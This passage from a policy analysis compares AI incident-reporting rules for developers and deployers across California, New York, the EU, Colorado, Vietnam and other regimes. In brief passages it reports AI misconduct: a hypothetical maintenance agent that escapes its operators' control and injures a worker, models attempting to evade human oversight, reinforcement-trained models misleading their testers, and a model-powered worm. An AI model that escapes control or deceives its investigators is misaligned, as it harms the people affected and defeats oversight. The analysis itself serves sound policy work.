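This does not exempt Anthropic from the laws, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the limit. Besides the original training run, the statutes count any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would have a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered. If Kaplan's figures leave out any of that later work, some of those Claude models could be above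 the limit.

Developers have to report only incidents that involve their frontier models, so a company covered by the law would not have to report a serious incident with a model below the compute threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report such incidents voluntarily, but RAISE does not. The EU's threshold is lower, so the provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have to report a serious incident there.

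Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's abilities, could widen the gap. The first version of RAISE counted some distilled models as frontier models, but the final text does not mention them. A distilled model could be highly capable and still fall below the limit, unless a regulator also counted the larger model's training.

Outsiders also have trouble checking which models qualify. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude had typically been too high. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and in doing so must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered.

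### Incidents the developer never hears about

Suppose a factory uses a maintenance agent that a vendor built on a frontier model. The agent gets out of its operators' control and injures a worker, which could well be a critical safety incident. The factory knows about the injury, and the vendor may know, but neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires them to tell the model's developer or the state. The developer's deadline to report, 15 days under SB 53 or 72 hours under RAISE, would begin only if it learned of the incident.

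Developers must publish a way for people to contact them, and the factory could use that or the state's public channel to report the incident. Reporting would be voluntary, though, and a factory that feared a lawsuit might stay quiet. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, a deployer in that position would have to notify the provider immediately.

The recruitment tool is even further outside the scope of these laws. Its vendor did not train a frontier model, and age discrimination is not a critical safety incident, even if it affects applicants at two hundred employers. That limit is reasonable for laws about catastrophe, but it means these laws cannot serve as a general system for learning about harm from AI.

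### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI published a policy brief, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, on what the summer's incidents implied for the American and European rules. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
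3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test legal safe harbours that encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and ensure that the industry shares the lessons.

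The proposals on near misses and on training, evaluation and internal use would directly widen what developers report. In California, the near-miss proposal would make more difference, because SB 53 already covers internal use if an incident is serious enough. Most of the other proposals would improve what happens before or after a report. For example, better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which could not tell whose model had attacked it.

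As GovAI summarises them, none of the seven would require deployers to report incidents. Deployers might benefit from the lessons developers shared with "industry", if that term included them. But the factory would have no duty to tell anyone about an incident involving its maintenance agent, however broadly the law defined "incident".

Arnold and Llerena also want a lower threshold for reporting. They would require companies to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. To limit the burden, they suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the event. They also want authorities to have investigative powers, since the present forms require little more than a date and a summary.

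### Federal rules and bills

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Other laws apply to some of the consequences, as Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Reuters, September 2026). Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. These rules can apply to deployers as well as developers. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it.

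Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety tests. The order did not set up an incident reporting scheme, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended that agencies prepare for AI incidents and share information about security threats, but did not require developers to report anything.

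Congress is considering several bills. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, and a Senate proposal that would require them to show they took reasonable steps to prevent harm. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers serious-incident reporting and independent evaluation, according to RadarFirst, a company that sells incident-management software.

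A federal law could replace the state rules, and the Trump administration is already trying to limit them. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In both California and New York, the state's office may let developers comply by following federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. New York would still require copies of the reports, while California could accept a federal scheme under which it received none.

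## Direct duties on deployers and reports from users: precedents, proposals and objections

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 would have required deployers to notify the state attorney general if they discovered that one of their AI systems had caused algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on age, race, disability or another protected characteristic. Deployers would have had to report it without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days. The duty applied to systems that made decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, or that weighed heavily in them.

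The Act also required vendors, which it called developers, to disclose known discrimination risks to the attorney general and to deployers within 90 days of discovery, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a guide by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A credible report from a single deployer was enough to start the 90 days.

None of this took effect. Legislators postponed the Act to 30 June 2026 and then scrapped it before then, after critics said its obligations would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The law firm Ogletree Deakins confirms that it contains no duty to notify the attorney general of discrimination. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC counts that duty among the "important safety and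 testing requirements" that the rewrite removed. The new law will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### The recruitment tool in Colorado

If Colorado's 2024 Act had taken effect, a Denver employer that found its recruitment tool was rejecting older applicants would have had up to 90 days to tell the attorney general. A firm with forty applicants could not have excused itself on the ground that few people were affected, because the Act, unlike the European Commission's draft guidance, did not require large-scale interference with rights. The firm could still have disputed when it had "discovered" discrimination, because a gap in rejection rates is evidence of unlawful treatment but not proof.

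The Act also required larger employers to review each high-risk system at least once a year for discrimination, whereas an EU deployer has to compare outcomes by age only if the provider's instructions call for it. Firms with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the review if they met certain conditions, but they still had to report any discrimination they discovered.

Colorado's Act was weak on this point because it required the employer to notify the attorney general but not the vendor. If the employer waited the full 90 days and then told both, the vendor would have had another 90 days to warn its other 199 customers. Some of them could have gone on rejecting older applicants for almost six months. That is far too slow for a warning, though it might suit an enforcement agency building a case.

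Under the replacement law, the employer will not have to notify the state. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that the employer must keep records for at least three years after a decision. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The law may not cover the tool if it only prepares material for a recruiter who makes the decision. Ogletree Deakins considers this exception important for employers.

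The remaining disclosures go mainly to the people a decision affects. A rejected applicant may learn that software influenced the outcome, and can still sue under existing discrimination law. But a notice to one applicant would not show how the tool treated the others, a comparison the 2024 Act would have required larger employers to make.

### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's guidelines on AI in finance, revised in June 2026, also cover organisations that use AI, but they do not appear to create a duty like Colorado's. The country's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC, 2026), calls them self-regulatory and recommends that each company apply them at its discretion, according to its resources and the risk of the service. The FSC's summary lists seven principles, including human supervision and clear responsibilities for executives, but does not mention reporting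 AI incidents to a supervisor. Companies that use "high-impact" AI must also follow the country's general AI law.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, goes much further and puts duties on private users. Under Article 12, as translated by the government news portal VGP in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority when a serious incident occurs. Deployers and users must record the incident, promptly give notice of it and help fix it.

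The law's definition of a user includes any person or organisation that interacts directly with an AI system or uses its output and, unlike its definition of a deployer, does not exclude personal use. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home is therefore a user, and if the advice causes significant harm, that person appears to have a legal duty to report it. The duty also covers many near misses, because the definition of a serious incident includes events that only pose a risk of significant harm. A rejected job applicant would have no such duty, because the law treats people affected by a system as a separate group.

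Article 12 does not specify whom a user must notify. Article 14 requires users of high-risk systems to notify the deployer, but a person using a chatbot at home may have no deployer to notify. Under the law, incident reporting will go through a national portal.

The deadlines come from a government decree, and two law firms describe them differently. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), providers and deployers must send a preliminary report within 72 hours of an urgent incident or five working days of another serious one, and a follow-up within 15 days. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* mentions only providers and the 72-hour limit. Neither firm gives a deadline for users, and the portal had not opened when Tilleke & Gibbins wrote in June. An authority would also have trouble finding people who had failed to report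 harm to themselves, so the duty on private users is probably hard to enforce and serves mainly to invite reports.

### Medical devices and data breaches

American hospitals have had to report harm from medical devices since the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. The hospital does not have to establish the cause. The manufacturer investigates and sends the FDA its own report. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they recurred. Hospitals and patients may report those voluntarily.

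Under a similar rule, the factory whose maintenance agent injured a worker would have to report the injury to the agent's vendor. If the worker died, the factory would also have to tell the authority.

Congress imposed the duty after its audit office found in 1986 that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Compliance has been poor. After inspecting 17 hospitals, the FDA said in 2016 that some had not filed required reports of deaths or serious injuries and that staff often did not know the rules. It believed that other hospitals were also reporting little or nothing. Manufacturers still file the great majority of device reports.

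A legal duty can nevertheless produce many more reports than a voluntary system. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two systems for recording medical errors. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals nationwide, received 176 reports from the state through its voluntary system in roughly the same period.

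Part of that gap probably exists because the two systems counted different events. The Joint Commission asked only for those that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. The extra reports were useful, however. Dixon and Frase credit New York's data with informing new procedures to prevent operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, although one year's change in such small numbers is weak evidence that the procedures worked.

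EU data-protection law gives the reporting duty to the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, known as the controller. The controller must report a breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A supplier that processes the data on the controller's behalf only has to inform the controller without undue delay. If an employer's payroll supplier loses staff records, the employer files the report. This is the reverse of the AI Act's main route, in which the supplier files the formal report after hearing from its customer.

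The data-breach rule works even though the controller often knows less than its supplier about what went wrong, because the controller can send information in stages and the supplier must help it. The controller also knows whose data it held and how the loss could harm them. An employer using a recruitment tool is in a similar position, because it knows who applied and can work out who lost a chance of a job.

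Two transport schemes spread reporting across more groups. In 2021, the US road safety regulator ordered both manufacturers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to report crashes. It recorded 522 crashes from July 2021 to May 2023, compared with 42 that it had investigated from 2016 to 2021. American aviation has a voluntary, confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report hazards as well as unsafe events.

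### Proposals that combine several reporters

Dixon and Frase conclude from these sectors that no single channel is enough. They propose a mandatory channel for certain incidents, a voluntary one for those outside the mandate, and a third for the public, journalists and watchdog groups. All three would collect a common set of facts so analysts could compare reports across industries. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes.

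Their plan does not specify who would have to use the mandatory channel. It refers only to "relevant AI actors", which, under the definition they cite, can include anyone from a researcher to an end user. The brief also surveys laws proposed in other countries, including a Brazilian one that would have required both providers and operators to report severe incidents.

In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that the government begin with its own use of AI. Departments would report incidents in public services to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which would build the capacity to monitor and investigate incidents. Meanwhile, regulators and outside experts would identify the most serious gaps in existing reporting rules. A ministry using AI to assess benefit claims is a deployer, so the plan would test reporting by deployers without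 imposing costs on private firms. But it would provide little information about employers or banks until the government extended it.

In June 2025, an expert report on frontier AI commissioned by California's governor noted that reporting mandates usually apply to businesses, while members of the public may report if they choose. SB 53 follows that division but requires only one kind of business to report.

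In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise a memo they wrote for New York State in October, which proposed extending the reporting mandate in the state's RAISE Act. They argue that reporting should "span the deployment supply chain" because developers cannot observe what happens to open-weight models after release. They would also judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where an organisation uses it and which tools it can operate, because a threshold based on computing power does not account for AI agents.

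University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The experiment shows why developers cannot be the only reporters. It is a weaker argument for duties on deployers, because a criminal who released such a worm would not report it, and the first report would come from a victim. A software company that retrains an open-weight model to control industrial equipment is a better example. It is a lawful business, it knows which safeguards it removed, and an authority could fine it for failing to report.

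Matias and Zhang add two cautions that apply no matter who reports. AI models trained by reinforcement learning have incentives to mislead the people who test or investigate them, and researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. There are also no agreed standards for incident reports or the analysis that should follow, so reports from thousands of deployers would be hard to compare.

### Objections to duties on deployers

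Deployers seldom know why a system failed. The employer in the recruitment example, for example, cannot inspect the tool's scoring. That is a good reason not to require a diagnosis from deployers, but they can still report that the system failed. When American federal agencies report cyberattacks, their guidelines call for notice within an hour and leave the analysis of causes to the end, according to Dixon and Frase.

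Deployers will sometimes misidentify the cause of an incident in their early notices. A hospital might attribute a missed diagnosis to its software when a doctor had ignored a correct warning, and the vendor would have to spend time disproving the claim. A deployer's notice should therefore count as a suspicion until someone with access to the system has checked it.

Fear of lawsuits may be a bigger obstacle. IAPS raised this concern about frontier developers, but deployers have at least as much to fear, because they usually made the decision that hurt someone. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, for example, an employer would have had to send evidence of discrimination to the official who could sue the employer.

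The medical-device law offers a partial answer by generally barring people who sue over an injury from using a hospital's report as evidence, unless the hospital knew the report contained false information. Under such a rule, courts can still examine the underlying facts, so a rejected job applicant could still demand the employer's hiring data. Yet FDA inspections found hospitals failing to report even with this protection, which suggests that ignorance of the rules and lack of training matter too. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest, because they think RAISE gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting.

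The concern for smaller companies that shaped SB 53 applies more strongly to deployers, many of which are small. Filing a notice need not be expensive, since the OECD's form has only seven mandatory questions and a first notice could have fewer. Detecting a problem costs more. A firm with forty applicants may have no one who can tell whether a tool is biased or its results are due to chance, and it may have too few applicants for anyone to tell. The vendor could pool results from two hundred customers if they agreed to share them. Colorado's compromise exempted many small firms from the annual review but still required them to report what they found, which left the cost of searching to firms better able to pay it.

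A broad duty could also give authorities more reports than they can use, as the Frontier Model Forum warned. If one fault affected all two hundred employers, an authority might receive two hundred notices about it. Data-protection authorities face the same problem when one supplier's breach affects many customers, and their guidance lets the supplier notify on behalf of customers who have authorised it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting mandatory reports to breaches likely to put people at high risk, and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

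Duplicates are also informative, because two hundred notices about one recruitment tool would show that the fault was widespread. A single employer cannot know this, and the EU's draft test for discrimination depends on it. An authority that gave each product an identification number could group the notices automatically and investigate once. Vietnam's portal is supposed to issue such a number when a provider registers a medium-risk or high-risk system.

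Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects more to the number of different state rules than to any single duty. He has called for a pause on new AI regulation and warned that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. Polis voiced a similar worry when he signed Colorado's Act in 2024. A multinational employer using the recruitment tool could have had to report within 90 days in Colorado, immediately in the EU and within five working days in Vietnam. Vietnam may also require separate reports under its cybersecurity and data-protection rules, according to Tilleke & Gibbins.

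Common forms, single portals and federal rules that replaced state rules would reduce this burden. But the objection applies at least as strongly to developers, which sell the same model in many countries, as to deployers. A hospital or a local employer usually answers to one country's authorities. Conflicting rules are therefore a reason to coordinate reporting rather than to exempt deployers in particular.

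Developers and deployers would want different rules. A vendor would usually prefer its customers to report to it first, so that it could fix the fault and give the authority its own account. An employer might prefer to go straight to the authority if it suspected that the vendor would blame the way it had used the tool. According to Constangy, Colorado's new law divides fault in discrimination cases between developer and deployer by their relative responsibility. Each therefore gains financially from evidence that the other was at fault. If only one of them reports, the authority's only account comes from a party with a stake in the outcome.
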